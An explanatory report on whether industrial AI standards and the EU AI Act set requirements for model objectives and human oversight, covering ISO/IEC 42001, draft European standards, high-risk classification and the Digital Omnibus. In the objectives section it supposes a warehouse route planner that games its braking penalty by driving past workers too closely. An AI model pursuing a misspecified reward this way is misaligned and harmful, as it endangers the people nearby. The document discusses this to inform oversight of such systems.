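# Do industrial AI standards set requirements for model objectives and human oversight?

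## What the standards are and how they bind

Industrial AI standards are published documents that set out how a company should develop, buy and run AI systems, or what properties those systems must have. Factories, warehouses and logistics firms encounter them when they use AI to plan production, route vehicles, inspect goods or steer robots. Most are not specific to industry and apply equally to hospitals and banks. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both international standards published in 2023. European standards bodies are writing more to support the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes duties based on the risks an AI system poses. China also has its own standards.

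A technical standard is a text that specialists agree on so that other people can refer to it instead of negotiating each point afresh. Standards bodies, not legislatures, write these texts. The two main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies that send experts to technical committees. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 23894, according to the foreword in SIST's *Information technology* (2024), the copy that Slovenia's standards institute circulated. A country can then adopt an international text as its own, as India did with ISO/IEC 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the original without changes.

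A standard is not binding on its own, so a firm needs some other reason to follow it. Often a customer requires it. For example, a retailer that hires a logistics company to run its warehouse can make conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 a term of the contract, so that a lapse is a breach. A firm may also want a certificate, which an outside body issues after an audit, to show to buyers and insurers. A law can also give firms an advantage for following a standard, and the EU does this more systematically than most jurisdictions.

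### Requirements, guidance and what they apply to

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity, while "should" and "can" mark guidance from which it may depart and still conform. Clause 4.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up, document, maintain and keep improving an AI management system. Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance. In the wording that SIST reproduces, risk management "should take into account the whole system", including its effects on the surroundings and on the people involved. A warehouse operator who assessed only the camera software of a sorting robot, and not the conveyor or the staff beside it, would depart from this guidance but would not breach the standard.

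The verbs in a standard are a more reliable guide to what is compulsory than the labels on its parts. Of the four annexes in ISO/IEC 42001, A and B are "normative", which usually means they form part of the standard's provisions, and C and D are "informative", which means they are background. Yet annex B is titled "Implementation guidance for AI controls", so a reader has to check the wording of each sentence in it to know whether it is compulsory.

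Standards also differ in whether their provisions apply to an organisation or a product. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which sets rules for how an organisation runs its policies, processes and records. An auditor checks clause 4.4 by reading documents and interviewing staff. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, is a product standard. It requires the emergency stop function to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine. An inspector can check this by starting the machine and pressing the button.

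Both provisions use "shall" and are requirements, but they apply to different things. Conformity with a product standard means that the machine meets the requirements, whereas conformity with a management system standard means that the company does. Two logistics firms can both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while their robots behave quite differently, because each firm has assessed its own risks and chosen its own controls.

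### The two international standards

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A manufacturer of robot arms and a warehouse that rents them can both seek certification. The standard shares its clause numbers, clause titles and much of its text with ISO's other management system standards, such as those for quality and information security, so a factory that already follows one of those can extend its existing management system to cover AI. The introduction in the Bureau of Indian Standards copy says only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its AI systems. It also states that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes, and that organisations can combine other frameworks, other standards and their own experience to implement them.

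ISO/IEC 23894 consists entirely of guidance on managing risk, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It is based on ISO 31000, a general risk management guideline from 2018, and keeps the same clause structure, with material on AI added where this was judged necessary. For the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised, the table of principles has the entry "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". Other additions are more substantial. For example, the standard advises organisations to seek dialogue with varied internal and external groups, because AI can affect people they had not previously counted as stakeholders.

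The two documents also share a definition of risk that is broader than a safety engineer would expect. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", and an effect is a deviation from the expected, positive or negative. The term therefore covers unexpected profits as well as injuries. ISO/IEC 23894 includes a note cautioning that other international standards, especially those on safety, use "risk" only for possible harm, and that the difference often confuses people who try to apply them.

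China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. A firm may depart from a GB/T standard unless a contract or regulation makes it binding.

### How a European standard acquires legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk AI systems, to which its main technical duties apply. The Act states in general terms what these systems must achieve, and a harmonised standard is meant to turn that into specifications that engineers can build to and testers can check against.

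The process starts with a formal request from the Commission, which sent one on AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose experts write a draft. The draft then goes out for "enquiry", during which interested parties send comments through the national members. Under the normal rules, the members then hold a formal vote, and the standard is ratified.

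At that point the text is a European standard, but it has no special standing in law until the Commission assesses it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Tretow (2026), in a German law article, describes this publication as the point when a privately written text gains de facto force. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

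The reference creates a presumption of conformity. A provider, the party that develops an AI system or supplies it under its own name, must satisfy the authorities that a high-risk system meets the law. Without a harmonised standard, it has to argue this from the law's general wording on, for example, effective human oversight. If it shows that the system conforms to such a standard, the authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they have grounds to think otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, since a provider may prove compliance in another way, but doing so is slower and less certain, and few companies will choose it if they can avoid it.

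In the 2025 request, the European Commission said the presumption of conformity covers the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but only to the extent that the cited standards, or the cited parts of them, deal with those requirements. European drafters therefore attach an annex, by convention called ZA, that matches a standard's clauses to articles of the law. For example, a company that follows a harmonised standard on data quality gets no presumption of conformity with the article on human oversight.

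Quality management is covered by Article 17, which is outside the range of articles mentioned in the request. The European Commission nonetheless discussed standards for Article 17 in terms of presumption of conformity when it replied in February 2026 to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. How much protection a quality management standard gives a provider will depend on the amended Act and the exact wording of the decision that cites the standard.

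The same reply explains why the EU did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission considered the standard for Article 17 and found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as uncertainty in reaching an organisation's own aims, while the AI Act defines it in terms of harm to people. As for purpose, "quality" in the October 2025 draft of the European replacement, EN 18286, can be understood as compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers, according to the introduction in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales page with a free sample of the text. The draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A factory certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may well be able to reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate itself carries no presumption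 under Article 17.

For its final review of each standard the Commission will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of its criteria bear on how much a standard can demand:

- The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and should show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it.

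If the Commission applies these criteria strictly, they push European drafters towards product standards. A quality management standard does not fit the last criterion well, because Article 17 itself places a duty on the provider's organisation. That reason does not apply to drafts on oversight or accuracy. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

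The Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 if the finished standards fall short. It said in its reply that it was not planning any but would reconsider if it judged the delivered standards inadequate, and that it might issue guidance for use until the delayed standards are ready.

### Where the European set stands

The standards are late, and the EU's legislators acknowledged this when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. In recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, they attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delayed standards and slow preparations at national level. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act now takes full effect in 2028.

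CEN and CENELEC had already announced measures on 30 October 2025 to bring publication forward, according to Prickett's trade press article *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. One measure, as summarised by the reference site Longterm Wiki, lets them publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote. This saves months, but it removes the later formal vote, which is the last point at which national bodies can reject a text once the comments are in. EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote anyway, because iTeh Standards lists the close of a vote on formal approval in June 2026.

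EN 18286 is the furthest along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The risk management standard is a stage behind. The draft in SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a cover date of May 2026.

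| Document | Subject | Latest recorded step, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved July 2026; reported as cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; enquiry to October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness draft | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation; no citation reported |
| European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | No citation reported; Commission found the international text unsuitable for Article 17 |

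The letters "prEN" mark a draft. A company can use a draft to prepare, but following it brings no presumption of conformity, and the wording can still change. The only European AI standard with a reported citation deals with how a provider organises itself, so providers still have to work from the wording of the Act for human oversight and accuracy, the two subjects closest to what a machine does on a factory floor.

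EN 18286 also leaves out many of the companies that use industrial AI. It covers organisations that provide AI systems, so it is not meant for a warehouse that buys and runs a finished routing system, which the Act calls a deployer. A factory that builds its own scheduling model does count as a provider, because it puts the system into service. The October 2025 draft gives an in-house system for internal use as an example of this.

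### Who drafts the standards and who can read them

A committee of experts decides whether a sentence about human oversight uses "shall" or "should". For a company that relies on the presumption of conformity, that choice matters about as much as the wording of the law, so the membership of JTC 21 is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations made public, and consultants required to name their clients.

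The European Commission answered with a survey that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reply gives no response rate and an independent expert may be a consultant with industrial clients, which is what the complainant wanted disclosed. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since a large firm can pay someone to attend every meeting for years and a charity usually can't. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's membership list does not show professional affiliations.

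Some of the Commission's other points are stronger. Four organisations that receive EU funding to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions follow the committee, and the small-business body chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body has experts in every working group. The Commission also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and much of the technical knowledge with them. That is a fair objection to those rules, but it does not explain why affiliations have to stay private.

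Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, and seven had registered by February 2026. They advise on what the law means and, according to the Commission, do not take part in the drafting.

Secrecy is the other complaint. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part or whom they work for, unless that person agrees or the official minutes already contain the information. In a letter of April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had settled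 the question of access only for finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office put the call for openness in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those bodies. For now, outsiders can see that a clause ended up as guidance but cannot find out who argued for that or why.

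Even finished standards are hard to obtain. ISO, IEC and the European bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them, and free samples typically end partway through the definitions. In March 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. On that reading, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026. The drafts on risk and oversight remain closed, and the ruling does not give access to ISO/IEC 42001 unless the Commission cites it.

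A contents list shows that a standard has a clause on a subject, but not whether the clause's verb makes it a requirement, which limits how firmly anyone without the full text can describe the standard. For example, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a clause headed "Verification and validation", but the heading doesn't show whether a provider must run any particular test. Published descriptions of a standard need even more caution. A notice in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects the standard addresses, yet no clause in the draft's contents list has that title. Human oversight may appear under another heading or in the final version. It could equally be covered by a single line telling the provider to have a procedure for it.

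### Three questions for each document

Suppose a model in a warehouse assigns routes to robots and to the people who work among them. Whether a standard changes anything for those people depends on three questions. The answer to any of them can be a full "yes" only if the standard sets a requirement for the system itself, not just for the company's records.

1. Does the standard constrain what the model pursues? If engineers trained the model to maximise parcels per hour and nothing else, would the system fail to conform?
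2. Does it secure a person's power to intervene? Can a supervisor reject a route or halt the robots, with the time and the information to do so?
3. Does it require tests of behaviour? Must anyone run the finished system through a blocked aisle, a failed sensor or a worker in the wrong place, and measure what it does against a limit set in advance?

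## Which factory and warehouse systems the rules cover

The EU AI Act applies its main technical duties to high-risk AI systems and largely exempts other industrial AI. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The company that uses the system also has duties. None of these duties apply to a system outside the high-risk category, regardless of how much of the factory it controls.

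### The two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they apply harmonised standards throughout, but the system stays high-risk even if they take that option.

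Article 6(2) classifies a system as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment and critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its assessment and register the system.

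Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Adding a person to approve each output does not change that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider can't use that oversight to avoid the high-risk classification. The guidelines are not binding and date from May 2026, before the Act was amended, but they are useful because they apply the definitions to specific cases from logistics and manufacturing. The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

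### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a part of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A part is also a safety component if its breakdown or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

A provider has a lot of control over the purpose test, because it writes the manual, but less over the failure test, which depends on how the machine behaves when the AI fails. The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only adjusts heating times to a family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst outcome is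 a cold room or a higher bill.

The July 2026 amendments added the explanation of "safety function" because legislators thought the old definition could cover too much. They also inserted Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and similar functions. Article 6(1b) puts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety back in scope, so the exclusion changes little for people on a factory floor.

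In the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, Article 3(14) mentions property but Article 6(1b) does not. An optimiser whose failure could wreck equipment such as a kiln, but hurt nobody, may therefore no longer fall into the category.

### Sorting common industrial uses

Collision avoidance on a forklift meets the purpose test because it is meant to stop the truck from hitting someone. A robot arm's vision system is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the arm does with the images. The European Commission treats a camera system as a safety component if it detects a person in the robot's cell and triggers a stop or slowdown to prevent injury. A camera that only shows the arm where to grip a box has no such purpose, but it could still meet the failure test if misreading an image could make the arm hit a worker and nothing else would stop it.

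Neither system is high-risk unless third-party assessment is also required. For machinery, that requirement covers only the categories listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, the EU's 2023 law on machine safety. The same AI brake could therefore be high-risk on one machine and not on another.

Software that manages warehouse workers comes under the use route. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers three kinds of system:

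- systems for decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal
- systems that allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits
- systems that monitor and evaluate performance or behaviour

One of the European Commission's examples is a retail and logistics company whose scheduler assigns shifts, rest periods and on-call windows. The scheduler uses punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and managers' ratings to rank workers for each slot, and gives the best slots to those ranked highest. Lower-ranked workers get less important shifts, possibly fewer of them, and lower variable pay. This system is high-risk and cannot use the exemption. A system that rates workers on deliveries per hour also counts as evaluating performance.

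Task allocation falls outside point 4(b) if it relies only on neutral facts about the job, such as who is available, who is closest or who holds a forklift permit. On this reasoning, software that sends the nearest free picker to the next shelf is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it infers that one picker is faster than the others and gives that person the urgent orders. The draft also excludes monitoring that serves only medical or safety reasons, so a fatigue detector in a truck cab is not covered as long as nobody uses its readings to judge the driver's performance. A parcel-tracking system that reports routing errors only to the employee in charge is excluded for a similar reason.

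Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The draft guidelines limit point 2 to operators that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. An AI pressure sensor in the drinking-water network of such an operator is high-risk. A patrol robot in a heating plant is not high-risk if it can detect problems but cannot intervene. A factory that runs its own substation or water treatment is outside point 2 unless a member state has identified it as a critical entity.

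The draft is also less strict on infrastructure than the Act's definition. Under the draft, a system qualifies only if it performs a safety function, and systems that merely optimise efficiency or cost are excluded. This largely drops the Act's test of whether a system's failure would endanger people. Under Article 6(1b), an AI system that balances an electricity network to save money should qualify if it meets that test. The final guidelines will have to address this difference.

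Production scheduling and visual quality inspection normally carry no high-risk duties. A scheduler that decides which order runs on which line has no safety purpose, and a bad plan wastes time and money. It would come under point 4(b) if it also assigned people based on their past performance. Inspection for scratches or misprints is ordinary quality control. A missed crack in a weld on a vehicle's brake parts could kill someone, but the camera that inspects the welds is a component of the inspection line, not the vehicle, so the product route will rarely apply.

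Predictive maintenance systems could fall inside or outside the category. The European Commission lists detecting wear in safety-related parts, or in parts whose failure may injure someone, as a safety function. But in its infrastructure examples, it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A reasonable reading is that the category excludes a model that monitors a conveyor motor but may include one that decides when to replace a crane's hoist rope, depending on what else would detect a worn rope.

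A language-model agent that orders supplies is outside both routes, even if it can spend large sums, because purely financial loss doesn't count as a danger to health and safety. It can become high-risk if it also hands out delivery jobs to self-employed drivers and favours those who accept quickly, because it then allocates tasks by behaviour. Splitting the work between several agents would not avoid this, since linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one system under the draft guidelines. A warehouse that used a general ordering agent this way could also legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The European Commission adds that if a supplier markets a general-purpose system for almost any use, without clearly and consistently excluding high-risk ones, the supplier will be treated as intending those uses.

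| Use | High-risk? | When high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift collision avoidance | Yes, if machinery law prescribes third-party assessment | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Robot vision that stops the arm for people | Yes, on the same condition | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Robot vision that only guides the grip | Usually not | Usually never |
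| Scoring workers, or assigning tasks by their behaviour | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in water or electricity supply | Yes, for designated critical operators (draft guidelines) | 2 December 2027 |
| Predictive maintenance | Only if it has a safety function or its failure endangers people, and the other conditions hold | Depends on the route |
| Production scheduling | No, unless it assigns people by their behaviour | None |
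| Visual quality inspection | Usually not | Usually never |
| Agent that orders supplies | No | None |

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The dates in the table come from the amending regulation of July 2026, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July. Because standards and national preparations were late, the regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route. As of December 2026, these duties do not apply to any industrial system.

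Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this to a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells the first copy of a worker-scoring program in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. Software usually changes in that time, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change of design.

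The larger change for industry is that the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but not to those in Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including Article 6(1), which classifies it as high-risk. The forklift's collision system is therefore still classified as high-risk, but the high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly.

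The Commission must restore those duties by adopting delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the adopted text, these acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028". Parliament and the Council can block delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but cannot rewrite them. They have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission will have to finish well before August 2028.

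In the meantime, machines come under general machinery law. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that covers occupational risks. EUROGIP adds that the regulation already deals with software and autonomous systems, though without the AI Act's specific requirements. Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own.

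Other industrial equipment stayed in Section A. An AI system that predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and triggers a shutdown will come directly under the AI Act in August 2028 if the equipment needs third-party assessment, while a robot arm in the same plant will come under the Machinery Regulation.

### The dispute over machinery

Trade unions opposed the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the Omnibus replaced clear duties with rules nobody has seen yet, which may be weaker. They also argue that standards can't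 fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and cannot create one.

The legislators justified the change in recital 42 of the Omnibus, writing that applying both laws to the same machine "might lead to overlaps", that machinery is a specific sector, and that the level of protection should stay consistent with the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani say that parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the change and presented simpler compliance as a matter of European competitiveness. EUROGIP sees a practical benefit for manufacturers, who in principle will not need a separate assessment under each law.

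That benefit looks smaller because the Act did not call for two separate procedures for products in Section A. Article 43(3) already makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law. The legislators also say in recital 37 that the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and list three articles that let companies merge the paperwork. This supports the unions' argument that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication. A better argument for the move is that machine builders and their inspectors can now work from one law, with AI requirements written for machines.

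The unions' case is weaker on timing. The high-risk duties had never applied to machinery, and without the move they would have started on 2 August 2028, the same day by which the delegated acts must apply. The extra year's delay comes from the general postponement, which also affects lifts and pressure equipment. There will be a gap only if the Commission misses its deadline, and the Omnibus contains no fallback for that. The new definition of a safety component also does not exclude the forklift brake, whose whole purpose is to prevent injury.

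The worry about content is better founded. The word "reflected" allows the Commission to adapt each requirement, and the list it must work from omits Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers. That article requires companies using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing one. Article 26 no longer applies to AI in machinery, and nothing in the Omnibus requires the Commission to replace it, so the forklift's manufacturer will eventually have AI duties again but the company running the warehouse may not.

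Other critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### What applies to an uncovered system

Some of the AI Act still applies to a scheduler or an ordering agent outside the high-risk category. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems, though they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 50 requires providers of systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff could come under this rule. Neither article requires anyone to test the system or to give a supervisor a way to stop it.

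A company can voluntarily seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and include the scheduler in its management system, but the AI Act does not require this.

A contract can set more specific requirements. The European Commission notes that operators of critical infrastructure may require compliance with the AI Act in their purchasing terms without revealing their official status, and that companies may buy systems built to the high-risk requirements for operational or liability reasons even if no law makes them. A warehouse operator could likewise demand test results, access to logs and a working manual override. Getting these terms depends on bargaining power, and a small firm that buys a standard package will mostly get the supplier's terms.

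Workplace law applies whether or not a system is classified as high-risk. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to assess the risks of the equipment they choose, prevent harm and consult workers when introducing new technology. If a production scheduler sets a pace that injures people, the employer must deal with it even though the software is not high-risk. Employment law may also apply. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns of legal risk where AI outputs influence how employers allocate work, manage performance or dismiss people. These laws place the duty on the employer, who may have no access to the model and no say in how the supplier trained it.

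## Objectives: the company's aims, the intended purpose and what the model is trained to pursue

The word "objective" occurs throughout AI standards, but it usually refers to something a company wants, not to what engineers train a model to pursue. Suppose a supplier sells route-planning software to a warehouse where robots and people share the aisles. "Objective" could then refer to any of these:

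- The organisational objective is a result that the warehouse company sets for itself, such as fewer injuries or a lower cost per parcel.
- The intended purpose is the supplier's stated use, such as planning safe and efficient routes.
- The training objective is the quantity that the supplier's engineers set the model to increase or reduce. It usually takes the form of a loss function, which scores errors, or a reward function, which scores good results.
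- The learned goal is what the finished model in fact acts to bring about.

The company's aims, the system's intended purpose and the model's training objective can differ even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose a company wants fewer injuries, so it buys software intended to plan safe routes. The engineers have no formula for "safe", so they reward the model for each item picked and subtract a penalty each time a vehicle brakes hard. The model may then learn to send vehicles past people at a steady speed and far too close, because a vehicle that never brakes avoids the penalty. The company could still honestly report that it has a safety objective and that hard braking has fallen.

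A standard constrains what the model pursues only if it has a provision on the training objective or the learned goal. Provisions on company objectives and intended purposes are much more common.

### ISO/IEC 42001: objectives belong to the company

Clause 3.6 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", and a note adds that the organisation sets its own AI objectives, in line with its AI policy. Other notes allow an objective to be called a "purpose", "goal", "target" or "operational criterion", and to apply to a single product. A company could therefore adopt the planner's scoring formula as one of its AI objectives, but the standard does not require this.

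Clause 6.2 requires a company to establish AI objectives at the relevant functions and levels, write them down, monitor them, communicate them and update them. The objectives must be measurable where practicable. The company must also plan what it will do to reach them, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. "Cut collisions between robots and staff by a fifth during 2027", with a named manager and an incident log, would satisfy the clause. So would "raise picks per hour by a tenth". The objectives must fit the company's own policy and take account of requirements that already apply to it, such as laws and contracts, but the clause does not rank safety above output, so a company can hold both objectives without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

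The standard also has a list of controls in annex A, which are measures that a company can use to manage its risks. A company compares its own measures with this list and must justify any that it leaves out. Five of these controls concern objectives, system requirements or intended use:

- A.6.1.2 requires a company to document objectives for responsible development and to build measures for achieving them into the development process.
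- A.6.2.2 requires it to specify and document requirements for new AI systems and for major enhancements.
- A.6.2.3 requires it to document a system's design on the basis of organisational objectives, documented requirements and specification criteria.
- A.9.3 requires it to document objectives for responsible use.
- A.9.4 requires it to make sure that people use the system as intended and according to its documentation.

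A.6.1.2 could affect training the most. The guidance on it, in the Bureau of Indian Standards copy, uses the example of a company that adopts fairness as an objective, which should build it into the requirements specification, data, model training and testing. The same would apply to a company that adopts safety, so a planner it trained on picks alone would be hard to reconcile with the guidance. But the guidance is worded as "should", and it does not explain how to turn an objective such as safety into a term in a reward function.

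The guidance on A.6.2.2 advises a company to document "the rationale for developing an AI system and its goals". That could mean the goals of the system, which would include its training objective, or the goals of the project. The examples that follow suggest the second meaning, since they cover the reason for development, such as a business case or a customer request, and how the company can train the model and meet its data needs. A company that gave its goal as "reduce walking time in hall 3" would probably have followed this advice.

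The guidance for A.6.2.3 lists design choices, including the learning approach, algorithm, type of model, training method, hardware, security threats and interface, but it does not mention the loss or reward function. The list is open-ended, and an auditor could reasonably argue that a loss or reward function is part of any system's design. The guidance on tools mentions "optimization methods" alongside algorithm types and evaluation methods. In that context, the phrase most naturally means the technique that adjusts the model, not the quantity being optimized.

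A company faces few consequences if it does not follow the advice to write down its system's goals. Clause 6.1.3 requires companies to consider the guidance in annex B, but the annex states that they need not document or justify their decision to follow or omit it. An auditor may therefore find no record of why the goals are missing.

Clause 4.1 sets a firmer requirement for the intended purpose, which a company must consider for every AI system it develops, provides or uses. But a warehouse that buys the planner could read the manual, set its own objectives for responsible use, follow the instructions and pass an audit without learning what the planner maximises.

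### ISO/IEC 23894: risk as an effect on objectives

ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2023) bases its approach to risk on the organisation's objectives. Its principles are meant to help an organisation manage "the effects of uncertainty on its objectives", including welcome effects as well as harmful ones, as in ISO/IEC 42001.

Annexes A and B of ISO/IEC 23894 cover objectives and risk sources. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists eleven objectives, including safety, fairness, privacy, robustness and maintainability. It also lists seven risk sources, including the complexity of the environment, the level of automation, hardware issues and machine learning, but neither list includes the training objective.

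The same headings appear in annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 with short descriptions. The entry on machine learning covers data quality and how the company collects data. A badly chosen reward would have to come under "flaws in design", which the annex gives as an example of a problem in the system's life cycle. The list would prompt a risk manager to check for faulty data, but not to check whether engineers had trained the model on good data with the wrong objective.

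The main text of ISO/IEC 23894 comes close only once to discussing what a model is trained to pursue. In advice on consulting stakeholders, it notes that machine learning often relies on data suited to fulfilling "its objectives", which seems to mean the objectives of the machine learning itself. The advice that follows covers risks in the data and does not discuss the objectives further.

### The Joint Research Centre's criticism

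*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, criticises this emphasis. It says international work tends "to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", and that standards for the AI Act should instead put risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights first. It makes the same criticism about data, saying that measures should address the risks a provider has identified and not merely support the organisation's wider aims. The brief represents its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's.

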